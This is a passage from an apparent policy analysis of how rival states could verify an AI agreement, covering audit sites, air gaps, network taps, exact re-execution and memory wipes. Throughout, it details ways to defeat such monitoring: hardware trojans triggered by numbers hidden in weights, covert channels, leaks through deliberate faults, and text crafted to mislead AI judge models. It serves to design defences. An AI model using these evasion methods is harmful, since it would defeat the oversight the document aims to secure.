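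However, if the aim is only to verify whether a state kept its promises, an enclosure that retains evidence of tampering is enough, perhaps with an alarm that erases the keys. A false alarm then leads to some lost work, an investigation and the installation of new keys. Destroying the accelerator makes sense only if the device has to keep enforcing the rules on a state that has openly abandoned the agreement, so the objection is strong against enforcement but fairly weak against verification.

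### Practice on spare units

A state that owns thousands of enclosures can use some of them to learn how to open the rest. Self-destruction hardly slows this down, because each ruined unit costs the state only money. Petrie and Aarne concede that state-level attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, and they find the cost of each additional break-in hard to estimate.

Aarne and Petrie reply that hiding a large training run could require tampering with thousands of devices. They would also make it harder to get devices to practise tampering with. Each device would appear in a register, record when it was switched off, and go to a trusted facility for destruction when it failed. A state that wanted to practise on 200 devices would have to explain their absence.

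Ordinary breakdowns weaken this reply. If a well-rehearsed method set off the alarm only once in 100 attempts, opening 1,000 enclosures would cause about ten alarms. At the Llama 3 fault rate, 1,000 accelerators would have about 150 hardware faults a year anyway, so a state might pass off the ten units disabled by alarms as normal failures. The parties would have to examine every failed unit closely enough to distinguish tampering from ordinary failure.

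The reply is even weaker for theft, because a thief may need to open only one enclosure to get the weights. A developer should therefore never rely solely on an enclosure in a building that the other side controls.

### The danger of control

A device that can stop forbidden computations can also stop permitted ones. If accelerators need a fresh licence every three months, whoever signs the licences can shut down a data centre by not issuing new ones. China's regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in features much weaker than this. A government could also use the system against its own citizens, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could extend surveillance and suppress legitimate activity.

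Requiring several signatures helps, but someone still has to choose how many. If a rule needs 7 votes out of 10, the others can together outvote a state with 3 votes, but a state with 4 can block any change. Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto. Their basic scheme requires all the main parties to sign a new rule but lets a majority extend existing ones, so that no single party can shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

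A more serious danger is that a state might secretly find a way around the restrictions on its own devices, then refuse to sign the update that would fix everyone else's devices or relax their restrictions. Its rivals would remain bound by rules that it could ignore. Aarne and Petrie admit that even the possibility of this could make binding rules unacceptable to major states. A guaranteed minimum of permitted computing would limit the harm to those rivals, but later updates must not be able to change that minimum, so nobody could fix a flaw in it without the owners' cooperation.

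They think an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable. Neither side could switch off the other's data centres. Owners would choose whether to install updates and could refuse to provide a certificate. The other side would notice the refusal and could respond, including by leaving the agreement.

If the device contains an interlock, that promise depends on the device's code and update rules. A component that controls the accelerator's only data path can always block traffic, and a later update could make it do so. A device that merely copies the traffic cannot block it, which makes it safer for a production cluster, where the verifier mainly needs a record and a shutdown could cripple a company or an economy. An audit cluster needs the interlock to keep both sides' secrets from leaking, but if someone abused it there, the developer would lose the use of only about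 100 accelerators.

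## The case for controlling the site, its data flows and its staff

An accelerator with a hidden way to copy out a model can do little harm in a building that almost nothing can leave. Supporters of site control accept that the chips may be insecure and focus on walls, cables, guards and staff. Their approach doesn't require a new chip, but two governments must be willing to let each other's people into a very sensitive place.

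Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. They apply this to the site where a verifier would re-run or test a developer's secret work. They expect mutual confidence in existing chips to be hard to reach, but say governments could limit how much information leaves the site and staff it with people who have little outside contact. MIRI adds that inspections require a tighter and more detailed agreement than remote checks by secure chips would. Site control therefore makes sense mainly when political will is easier to find than better hardware.

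### How a jointly controlled site could work

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) begins with the losses an owner wants to prevent before turning to threats and technical defences. Its design choices for a data centre facing a state attacker include the site's connections, the flow of material and the presence of people. In the shared test case, the losses to prevent are stolen weights, leaked questions and a false verdict.

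The site's location determines who could take it by force. Chinese soldiers could seize an American model at a site in China, and American soldiers could seize a Chinese model at a site in the United States. Scher and Thiergart mention building in a neutral country, which would have less to gain from a seizure, but someone would then have to transport the weights there. Cankaya wants confidential data never to leave the monitored facility, even in encrypted form, since a thief with an encrypted copy needs only the key. A small separate building on the developer's own campus would satisfy that rule. The developer would give up little, but the verifier would need its own guards there at all times.

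A site's security depends heavily on who builds it. In the 1980s, the United States found so many listening devices in the structure of its unfinished Moscow embassy that it stopped construction, and American crews later rebuilt the top floors. Two rivals sharing an audit site would both want inspectors present from the first day of construction. They could then fill the site with accelerators drawn at random from a stock that a laboratory has sampled.

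The host could guard the outer fence, but the machine room should have two locks, with each side holding the key to one. Before a test, both sides check the seals and start the machines with software that they have both read. The developer brings the weights and the verifier brings the questions, both on encrypted drives. Once the doors are locked, each side enters its own decryption key and the test begins.

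Nobody can be sure that an untrusted chip has erased its memory, so no equipment that has handled secrets should leave the site intact. Staff from both sides would together shred the drives and, eventually, the accelerators. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that price, replacing an audit cluster of 100 would cost about $3 million, or 0.1% of the price of a production cluster of 100,000, so the parties could afford to destroy the audit cluster every year.

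### Closing the ways out

The site would have an air gap, meaning that no cable or radio link connects its machines to an outside network. If data has to come in regularly, the parties could make one exception for a data diode, a link that works in only one direction. The simplest kind is an optical fibre with a light source at the outer end and a light sensor at the inner end. Because the inner end has no light source, software inside the site cannot send anything back through the fibre, not even confirmation that a file arrived. The sender therefore has to add error-correcting data or send everything more than once.

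An air gap does not stop every signal. Researchers have made disconnected computers transmit data by varying their fan noise, radio emissions or power use. These channels are slow, but at one bit a second a 256-bit key would leak in just over four minutes. Metal lining can block the radio signals, and sound insulation can muffle the fans. Power and heat are harder to hide because the site must draw electricity and release heat. The parties could add filters and batteries to the power supply, and give idle accelerators dummy work so that the site's consumption stays nearly constant.

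The verdict still has to leave the site. The safest format is a single "pass" or "fail", displayed at a time fixed in advance, which a person from each side copies down by hand. This prevents leaks through timing and extra decimals, but someone could still send a message by deliberately causing a breakdown, so the parties should investigate breakdowns as carefully as "fail" verdicts.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

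RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) comes closest to a worked-out design. It describes purpose-built sites for running trained models that leading states might want to steal. The system consists of strictly separated parts. Data diodes control the direction in which data moves, and mathematical proofs establish that the protocols between the parts behave as specified. Designers give the critical components only the features the job requires, which makes such proofs more practical.

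The design aims at Security Level 5, which *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes as a level that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions. These institutions may have expertise years ahead of anything public.

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make its design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Those restrictions would be desirable at an audit site anyway. An audit site's task would also be easier in one respect, because it can release just a single word, while an inference site has to send useful answers to its users.

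But RAND's site has one owner, which chooses the builders, guards and administrators and treats everyone else as a possible attacker. At a jointly controlled site, the most dangerous attacker is one of the parties in control. RAND says that builders could use proven technologies today, which is encouraging for diodes and partitions but isn't evidence that two rivals could agree on who installs them. The design also still needs detailed engineering and a prototype, and RAND recommends starting both now.

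### Which secrets a slow connection protects

Some sites will need to send out error messages or a short report as well as a verdict. The parties could then allow a very slow outgoing link. How much this protects a secret depends on the secret's size. One trillion weights at one byte each come to 8 × 10^12 bits. Sending them out would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second, the speed of an ordinary office connection, and about 254 years at 1 kilobit a second.

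| Secret | Size in bits | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 kilobit a second | At one pass-or-fail verdict a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion weights, one byte each | 8 × 10^12 | 2.2 hours | 254 years | About 150 billion years |
| The same weights, compressed to one bit each | 10^12 | 17 minutes | 32 years | About 19 billion years |
| 1,000 test questions of 100 bytes each | 800,000 | Under a millisecond | 13 minutes | About 15,000 years |
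| A 10-kilobyte description of a training method | 80,000 | Under a millisecond | 80 seconds | About 1,500 years |
| A 256-bit encryption key | 256 | Under a microsecond | A quarter of a second | About 5 years |

The second row reflects preliminary research, cited by Scher and Thiergart, suggesting that a thief could compress the weights to about one bit each, then retrain the model to repair the damage. Even then, stealing the weights over the kilobit link would take longer than they are likely to matter.

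A limit on the connection protects weights well but does little to protect training methods, the verifier's questions or keys. Even with the limit, the questions would take only 15 minutes to leak, and a description of a valuable training method less than 90 seconds. To protect methods, questions and keys, the parties have to allow almost no output.

Combining the results into one weekly verdict is also safer than releasing a separate verdict on each workload. If the site released separate verdicts on a million workloads a day, a rigged machine could in principle use them to send the 80,000 bits in about two hours, though it would have to report false failures, which would soon attract attention.

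The parties should also enforce the limit with a component that physically can't transmit data faster, because a software limit of 1 kilobit a second on a gigabit cable protects the weights only until someone raises it.

### Why the staff matter

A fingernail-sized microSD card can hold a terabyte, enough for the whole trillion-parameter model. A person with access to the right socket could fill it in under three hours at 100 megabytes a second.

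A thief who wants a smaller secret may not need a card. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that the techniques and know-how behind AI progress can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The experts they consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, even the weakest. Staff can also bring in devices, such as a radio transmitter or one of the small boards that attack a server's memory.

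The simplest precaution is to keep everyone out of the machine room while the accelerators hold secrets. An audit cluster of 100 accelerators would probably run for weeks between hardware faults, so with a few spares it could finish a test lasting several days unattended. If a repair could not wait, the parties would cut the power and wait for the accelerators' memory to lose its contents before unlocking the door.

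People should enter only in pairs, one from each side, so that neither side is ever alone with a machine. Guards would search everyone on entry and exit. Staff would also have to change into clothes provided by the site, because an ordinary search could easily miss a microSD card. Keeping two people from each side on duty around the clock takes about 17 people working 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for illness and holidays.

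The developer's engineers are the obvious choice to fix a model that won't load, but they are also best able to fake a result. They could stay outside the secure area, test their software there with dummy weights and hand over a finished version. A crew from third countries, kept separate from both governments' personnel, could then operate the machines. Either side might recruit a crew member, so the crew would also have to work in pairs and be searched.

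Some work requires a person to see the developer's secrets. A thorough evaluation may involve retraining the model or examining its internal calculations. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors in a mutually trusted data centre could be better suited to this than a TEE, because it is complicated to specify in advance everything an evaluator may do. But the inspectors would leave knowing the developer's methods. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors with access to code could live on site and have restricted communication with their home country for a period. If AI is advancing quickly, what they know may be obsolete within months or a couple of years.

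Past progress gives a rough idea of how long that period might be. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A trick that halves the computation needed for training is therefore worth about eight months of general progress. Some ideas last much longer, such as the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, which dates from 2017 and is still in use.

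### The INF inspections and the cost of isolation

Long postings at a rival's most sensitive sites have a good precedent. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, and Harack and colleagues say new methods of verifying missiles helped make it possible. Under the treaty, American inspectors lived beside a missile plant in Votkinsk, east of Moscow, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's plant for up to 13 years.

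American inspectors at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk watched the exits but did not tour the plant. The plant was allowed to make the SS-25 missile but not the banned SS-20, which had an outwardly similar stage, so the inspectors measured vehicles large enough to carry a missile and later X-rayed some of the cargo. In 1990, the Soviets moved missiles out without a scan because the two governments had not agreed on how the scanner should operate. An AI agreement would need to settle such details before the equipment arrives.

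Scher and Thiergart propose a similar arrangement for data centres, in which the two sides jointly watch the points where equipment enters and leaves. They cite the later START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons as the precedent. Searches at an audit site would have to be far more intrusive than searches for missiles, because guards would be looking for objects as small as a memory card.

INF inspectors could also report to their governments, so the treaty shows that rivals can accept resident inspectors, but not that they can cut inspectors off from home. Better precedents for isolation are China's national university entrance exam, whose writers live in seclusion without their phones until candidates have sat the papers, and the juries that courts sometimes sequester. Both kinds of isolation end at a roughly predictable time, but nobody can say in advance when an AI method will stop being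 valuable.

Isolation also raises legal problems. A worker may agree to six months without a phone and then change their mind after two, and in most countries an employer cannot stop them from leaving. The site could offer high pay that depends on finishing the posting, or a paid quarantine for anyone who leaves early, but a person who is ill or has a dying parent has to be able to leave. The INF Treaty gave inspectors protection from arrest similar to that of diplomats. The same protection at an audit site would make it hard to search inspectors thoroughly or prosecute one who stole a model, so the agreement would have to define which protections they give up.

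The personal burden would fall on a small group. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research, and the best inspectors would come from the same group. Many would not want to spend a year away from their families and their field. The highest levels of protection include vetting to government standards and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these levels to change how organisations work, and some of the measures may be impossible without government help.

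A company and its regulator can avoid most of these controls because they share a legal system. Confidentiality agreements and criminal penalties can replace much of the isolation, since an inspector who sells secrets to a competitor can go to prison. A locked room, searches and a short list of approved staff would probably be enough.

### Limits on the links between production chips

A production cluster can't operate in a sealed room, because it has to send answers to customers. But text contains far less data than chips exchange during training, and Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to keep a production cluster out of large training runs.

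One proposal would divide the cluster into pods of, for example, 128 accelerators. Chips within a pod would communicate at their full speed of 400 gigabits a second or more, but the link from each pod to the outside would carry only 1 megabit a second. Inspectors and cameras would check the cables and the position of a physical switch, without seeing any code, weights or data. Each pod might also need metal shielding, since a hidden radio as fast as a 5G phone could be enough for the pod to join a training run.

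The proposed limit is based on Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters. In the usual method of training, each pod processes different text and calculates a correction for every weight, and the pods then combine their corrections before the next step. At two bytes per weight, a pod's corrections come to about 810 GB every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB a second in each direction. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a pod needs at most 85 KB a second when the same model answers questions, so training requires about 1.5 million times as much communication.

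A cheating developer could narrow the gap. Published methods suggest that pods could combine their corrections 100 times less often and compress them by a factor of about 100, which would reduce the requirement to about 13 MB a second. A limit of 1 megabit (125 KB) a second is still about 100 times lower, so the training run would take roughly 100 times as long. Scher and Thiergart estimate that splitting the model's layers between pods instead would still leave training about 2,000 times slower than Meta's run, even with generous compression.

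An honest developer would need 75 days to load Llama 3.1 through such a link, so Scher and Thiergart suggest opening the fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. A cheater could use each opening to combine corrections, but at 6.2 seconds a step, the pods would run about 28,000 steps between openings. In the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite, the pods ran at most 500 steps before combining corrections.

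One weakness of these limits that cameras can't fix is that a pod can train a model by itself. If each H100 performs about 400 trillion operations a second, roughly what Meta achieved with Llama 3, a pod of 128 would need about 62 years to reach 10^26 operations. But it would reach 10^24, the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban training, in about seven and a half months. Pods would have to be much smaller to enforce that ban, and smaller still with newer chips.

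Another weakness is that training has come to look more like ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Most of the computation can go into producing these attempts, which are text and so can be sent over a slow link. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that interconnect limits might not slow this kind of training much, and frontier developers now rely on it heavily. The limits would also interfere with permitted services that produce images or video.

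Inspectors could cover part of the gap by briefly reading a developer's code while it runs an approved job and recording the job's power use and network traffic. Later they would only have to check that the readings still match. A developer could then no longer disguise training just by running it more slowly, because it would have to imitate one particular job closely. The inspectors would need this access again whenever the developer changed its main workloads, and each time they would learn enough to need the staff restrictions described above.

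Scher and colleagues' draft treaty reflects this preference for access. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, and better tamper-resistant mechanisms would later allow fewer intrusive visits. The treaty would also ban concentrations of more than about 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities.

### What isolation cannot prove

A rigged accelerator in a sealed room can give the wrong verdict even if it leaks no secrets. Guards can confirm that nobody touched the machine and that only a one-word verdict left the room, but they can't tell whether the verdict is correct.

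The air gap does not stop a developer from triggering a hidden trojan, because the developer supplies the model's weights. If a chipmaker friendly to the developer built a trojan that activates on a particular 64-bit number, the developer could hide that number among a trillion weights and get a "pass" whatever the model did. A data diode would not prevent this, because it would let the number in with the rest of the data.

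The parties could run public models whose outputs they already know, much as arms inspectors test a detector with a known radiation source. This would catch ordinary faults and crude tampering, but not a trojan that hasn't been triggered. Destroying the accelerators afterwards would protect the developer's weights, but it would also destroy the best evidence that a result was false.

Site control therefore helps the developer, who mainly fears theft, more than the verifier, who mainly fears a rigged verdict. It protects the verifier's questions and assures the verifier that the developer did not alter the machine after installation. To trust the verdict, the verifier would also need a second result from a machine that the same chipmaker could not have rigged.

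## The case for a system in which neither side trusts the other's chips

The simplest way to get a second result is for each side to bring its own machine. An American developer could rely on an American machine and a Chinese verifier on a Chinese one, and a verdict would count only if both machines produced it.

Cankaya bases a verification system on this idea. Arms-control researchers never managed to build complex electronics that both sides trusted, so Cankaya's design does not need a chip that both sides trust. Only the side that relies on a digital device has to trust it, and the other side checks everything the device sends out. The few parts that both sides must trust are simple optical components with no logic. In principle, engineers could build the system from parts already on sale and add it to existing data centres.

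### From a customer's request to a verdict

Suppose a customer sends a question to a developer's chatbot. The question travels over an optical fibre to a pod of a few hundred accelerators, and the answer returns the same way. A network tap on the fibre copies the traffic and sends out a hash of each group of packets. The verifier relies on this tap, so the tap has to be simple. It runs no software that someone could hack, and it can't separate one answer from the next.

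Both sides receive each hash and note the time. The tap does not add a timestamp, because the timestamp's last digits could carry a hidden message. The developer computes the same hash from its copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The developer then stores the traffic with a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which jobs.

Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link into a closed, guarded room at the developer's site. The developer must supply the matching traffic, the model weights and the settings needed to repeat each job. Each side's machine receives a copy, checks it against the hashes and repeats the computation. It also checks that the job followed the agreed rules, such as a rule that the model must be on a permitted list. A verdict leaves the room only if the machines get the same result. Cankaya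 recommends at least three machines, including one from a third party.

The verifier can also rescreen old records with better software, so a cheating developer would have to guess what future software might detect.

The hashes reveal nothing about the traffic as long as each one covers enough of it. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) consider a hash of a single token, the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step. A verifier could identify the token by hashing each of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens until one matched. Hashing 100 packets together makes such guessing infeasible.

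Storing the traffic is affordable. The same paper estimates that 100,000 accelerators would send out at most 1,260 petabytes a year, and that the hard drives to hold it would cost about €22.5 million. That is less than 1% of the data centre's cost, although it covers only one copy.

### Splitters and re-sent messages

The tap handles customers' conversations, so the developer needs to be sure that only hashes reach the verifier. The developer gets its copy of the tap's output from a fibre splitter. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibres so that the light divides between them. An inspector can examine the joint under a microscope, and either side can remove a splitter at any time and send it to a laboratory.

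Besides the intended bits, a rigged tap might send a hidden message in small changes to the light's wavelength or timing, which the developer's receiver would miss. The developer therefore puts its own equipment in the path. This equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and sends the same bits on as new light with its own timing, which removes the hidden changes.

The developer might alter the hashes on their way to the verifier. To detect this, a second splitter returns a copy of the re-sent message to the tap, which compares it with the original. Cankaya has not settled how the tap should alert the verifier if the two differ, because the tap's only connection to the verifier runs through the developer's equipment. The tap could perhaps stop sending hashes, which the verifier would notice.

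Traffic to and from customers needs more thorough cleaning, because a developer could use it to smuggle out the results of forbidden work. For example, one end of an internet connection can often freely choose its port number. Choosing between 5000 and 5001 sends one bit, so 1,000 connections a second could carry about 10 MB a day. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway on the line to replace such numbers with random ones.

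Whoever chose the random numbers could hide a message in them, so the two sides choose them together. Each side's device first publishes a hash of its number, then reveals the number, and the gateway combines the two. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule and has to keep their number and order fixed, because varying the number alone could carry about 19 bits every 10 milliseconds.

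### Using an accelerator without trusting it

Each side's machine has to be simple enough for that side to trust and fast enough to run a large model. No single chip is likely to be both, so Cankaya divides the machine into a small trusted device that manages the job and an ordinary accelerator that does the calculation.

The small device receives the developer's record of a job, including the output that the developer claims the model produced. It passes only the inputs to the accelerator, then compares the accelerator's result with the claimed output. A rigged accelerator never receives the claimed output, so it can match it only by doing the calculation correctly.

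Comparing two strings of bits is far simpler than running a model, and engineers may be able to prove mathematically that a circuit compares them correctly. Unlike flexHEG's guarantee processor, the small device doesn't have to repeat any of the accelerator's arithmetic. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, a research design in which a small device does repeat an untrusted processor's arithmetic before releasing the processor's output. Even that device took only 3,543 lines of hardware code.

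A Chinese verifier could therefore use Nvidia accelerators in the closed room, and an American one could use Huawei's. The accelerator's only connection runs through the small device, so a trojan in the accelerator has no direct way to send out the weights.

Hiding the claimed output from the accelerator works less well if the accelerator's maker is helping the developer. The developer supplies the inputs, so it could hide the output in one of them, perhaps in a prompt it wrote. A trojan in the accelerator could then find the output and return it. The verifier's best protection is to repeat some jobs on processors that the developer's allies did not make.

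The shared test case, in which a verifier puts secret questions to a secret model, needs one further change because there is no earlier output to compare with. Each side's machine has to run the model on the questions, grade the answers and compare its result with the other's. The verifier's machine then holds the weights, and the developer's machine holds the questions. Cankaya designed the checks on outgoing messages mainly to protect the developer, because in an ordinary audit only the developer has secrets to protect. Here, the verifier would need equally strict checks on everything that leaves the developer's machine.

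### How the related proposals differ

The gateway paper shares its lead author with the MIRI draft and covers only the recording of traffic. It places the gateway at the boundary of the whole data centre, which leaves fewer links to guard but produces no record of traffic between the accelerators inside. The gateway can't stop a forbidden computation, but it is meant to stop the results from leaving the data centre.

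Harack and colleagues also include commitments to a data centre's network traffic in their scheme, but they would check the samples at their neutral site, so they still depend on computers that both sides trust. Cankaya replaces those computers with several machines, each of which only one side has to trust.

The "Glass Perimeter", named after the fibre splitters, is a simplified account of Cankaya's design for a wider audience. It describes hashing each response separately, which would be convenient for auditors but would require a tap complex enough to recognise where a response begins and ends. It also suggests a way to audit training. If separate groups of computers each trained on their own share of the data and exchanged results only occasionally, an auditor could repeat one group's work without taking over the whole cluster.

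| Proposal | What records the work | Where the checks take place | What both sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Hardware that commits to data and traffic | A neutral data centre | The recording hardware and the neutral site's computers |
| Cankaya and colleagues | A gateway at the data centre's boundary | Outside the paper's scope | Optical parts and physical security |
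| Cankaya | Taps around pods or larger groups | A closed room at the developer's site | Optical parts and physical security |
| Glass Perimeter | Taps that hash each response | A closed room at the developer's site | Optical parts and physical security |

The last three proposals come from the same line of work, so their agreement is not independent support for the design. Nobody has built the whole system. The gateway exists as a Python simulation that handles about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/8,000 of the estimated output of a 100,000-accelerator cluster.

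The individual parts are further along. Germany's stock exchange records its network traffic with 60 commercial tapping devices, and researchers have used a programmable switch to build a traffic-cleaning device that can handle 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need a version of this device wired directly into an FPGA, and nobody has made one. The design therefore looks buildable, but there is no evidence yet of how well it would withstand a state trying to defeat it.

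### Whether AI computations repeat exactly

The checks in the closed room work best if repeating a computation gives exactly the same result, which computers do not guarantee. They round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and subtracting 1,000 leaves 0. Subtracting 1,000 from 1,000 first and then adding 4 gives 4. A GPU divides each sum among many circuits, and the order of addition can depend on how many requests it is processing at once.

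If the verifier has to tolerate small differences, a developer can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still get through after a statistical check of the outputs. Across 200,000 GPUs working at full speed, that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The estimate assumes that the developer controls every output, but this leak is still far larger than the others Cankaya and colleagues expect to remain.

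Exact repetition turns out to be easier than it sounds. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran a range of open models on Nvidia GPUs with unmodified software. Repeated runs matched bit for bit when the following stayed the same:

- the GPU model
- the weights and their number format
- the software versions
- the way the work was divided among GPUs
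- the batch size, meaning the number of requests processed together

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the developer has to log one extra number per step. The exceptions were some programs for models with compressed weights. These programs add partial results in whatever order they arrive.

Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. In one test on part of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. In principle, a Chinese verifier could use such a program to recheck an Nvidia job on Chinese processors, without relying on an accelerator that might contain a trojan. Rechecking would be slow, but Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of processors could recheck a useful sample.

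Exact rounding can expose hidden work, because the rounding of the declared answers may change if a developer secretly adds requests to a batch. This doesn't work with software such as DeepSeek-V4's, which gives the same result for any batch size.

A log of batch sizes will not always be enough. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports tests of models that turn text into numbers for searching. Repeated runs gave identical results, as in Cankaya's tests, but with one compressed number format the result also depended on the content of the other inputs in the batch. A developer using that format would have to store whole batches.

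The larger gap is between these tests and frontier AI. The imitation program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Most frontier models are of this type. Cankaya's repeated runs of such models on real GPUs did match each other, with one exception. All the tests used Nvidia hardware, and none covered training. Training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order more often than inference software does, though developers can choose versions that don't. Monitoring a training run would also require a perimeter around the whole cluster, or taps on its much faster internal links.

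Software updates create ongoing work. Moving between two versions of Nvidia's CUDA software changed a model's internal values by 1–5%, so the closed room would need every version the developer had used, including the developer's own.

### Results that never cross a tap

A tap records only what passes through its fibre, so a developer could try to send results out by radio or through the power lines instead. Cankaya thinks jamming and filters could realistically hold such channels below about a kilobit per second, but not eliminate them.

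Limiting hidden outgoing messages to a kilobit a second would keep a large model's weights inside for centuries, but it would not stop a developer from secretly using a forbidden model. At about 17 bits per token, a kilobit a second carries nearly 60 tokens a second, or five million a day. A small team could use that to read the output of a hidden AI researcher or hacker. It could send instructions as ordinary prompts, because the gateway does not limit hidden messages in incoming traffic.

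The verifier therefore also needs evidence that the accelerators had no time for hidden work. It can rerun a sample of the declared jobs to see how much of the hardware they used. If the declared jobs took up nearly all of a pod's capacity, little was left for anything else. The developer can still claim that some accelerators were idle, so the verifier might also check power readings.

The verifier can also have the developer wipe the machines' memory by filling all of it with random data that the verifier supplies. The verifier then asks for randomly chosen pieces of that data. If a machine returns them correctly and quickly enough, it probably has no room left for a hidden model.

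samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, reports first experiments with Nvidia H200s and puts the time for a complete wipe of a newer GB200 system at about 24 hours, mainly because disks are slow to write. Without the disks, a GB200 compute tray would take an estimated 43 minutes. A complete wipe every week would cost a cluster about 14% of its working time. Skipping the disks would reduce that to about 0.4%, but a developer could keep a hidden model on them.

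None of this helps with undeclared data centres, which the parties would have to find by other means, such as tracking chip sales.

### Leaks through deliberate faults

In the closed room, a malicious verifier's machine can't send out a message of its own, but it can still leak one bit at a time through whether it agrees or disagrees. Cankaya wants the parties to settle in advance how many disagreements to allow before they investigate.

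One bit is too low an estimate if the verifier can see which check failed. With 10,000 checks a day, choosing which one to spoil conveys about 13 bits, so twenty faults could leak a 256-bit encryption key. Releasing one combined result a day would prevent most of this leakage, but the parties would then have to investigate failures inside the room, because naming the failed check would release the same information.

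Cankaya's rule requires even encrypted data to stay at the site, so a leaked key would do limited damage. A short description of a valuable training method would be more useful to a rival, but sending it at a few bits per fault would take thousands of faults.

### Finding the cause of a mismatch

If the developer can't produce data that match a hash, it has clearly failed the check. If the data match but the repeated computation gives a different output, the developer may have lied about the job or logged the wrong settings, or one of its chips may have made an error.

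Running the job again can help identify the cause of a mismatch. An error that disappears on the second run was probably a random fault in the closed room. If one side's machine gives a different result from the others on every run, that machine is suspect. If all the machines produce the same result but it differs from the developer's record, the problem is in the record or the production cluster.

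In that last case, an honest developer may be unable to prove its innocence, because nobody can recreate a one-time fault in a production chip. The pattern of the error may help distinguish a fault from a false record. A single faulty calculation would often leave the first part of an answer intact, whereas a false record might not match at all.

A developer could exploit this uncertainty by cheating rarely. Suppose that accidental faults affect one job in 10,000 and the verifier checks 10,000 jobs a day. The verifier would then see about 30 mismatches a month. If the developer also falsified one job in 100,000, the verifier would see about 33, well within normal variation. The 200,000-GPU fleet in Cankaya's example handles about 17 billion requests a day, so at that rate its developer could hide about 170,000 forbidden requests a day. To detect such cheating, the parties would have to make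 accidental faults much rarer or investigate every mismatch.

Hashes aren't enough to check rules about how people use a model, because a hash can't show whether an answer helped someone commit fraud. Cankaya therefore suggests using AI models inside the room to judge the sampled conversations. These models will sometimes raise false alarms, and a conversation might contain text designed to mislead them. Repeating the judgment exactly on other machines won't catch these errors, because every machine that runs the same judging model will make the same mistake.

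### Flaws that the machines share

Agreement between the two machines gives the verifier less protection than it seems to, because a cheating developer can make its own machine confirm any false "pass". The verifier therefore relies entirely on its own machine, which the developer can attack through the data it supplies.

A third party's machine helps because the developer then has to fool two machines it doesn't control. If each has a 1% chance of containing a flaw the developer can exploit, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both contain one is 0.01%. If one flaw in ten is common to both, the chance rises to about 0.1%.

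Independent machines are hard to obtain. Most of the world's advanced chips come from a few factories, and most AI software builds on the same libraries. The need for exact repetition makes independence even harder, because every machine must follow the same rounding rules, and the easiest way to ensure that is to share code. SAFER PATH, an earlier design for computing safely on chips that may contain trojans, relies on a mixture of different processors, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip.

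A company and its regulator could avoid much of this trouble if both accepted the same audit machine. They would then need only the taps, the stored records and that machine in a locked room. The company would still want to see everything that left the room.

### Zero-knowledge proofs as a successor

Cankaya proposes eventually replacing the machines in the closed room with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer show that a particular computation gave a particular output without revealing the private data that went into it. The developer could prove that a recorded answer came from the weights it had committed to, and the verifier could check the proof on its own computer at home. The verifier's machines would never handle the weights, so they could not leak them.

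Producing the proofs takes a lot of computation. zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Cankaya argues that even at this speed, the method is practical if the developer proves only a sample of requests. With 100 GPUs, a developer could produce about 10,800 proofs a day. If none failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests had broken the rules. Those GPUs would be only 0.05% of the hardware in the 200,000-GPU example, but 0.028% of its 17 billion daily requests is almost five million.

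If the trend that zkLLM showed on small models continued, a model 100 times larger would need about ten times as much work per proof, but nobody has shown that the trend extends that far.

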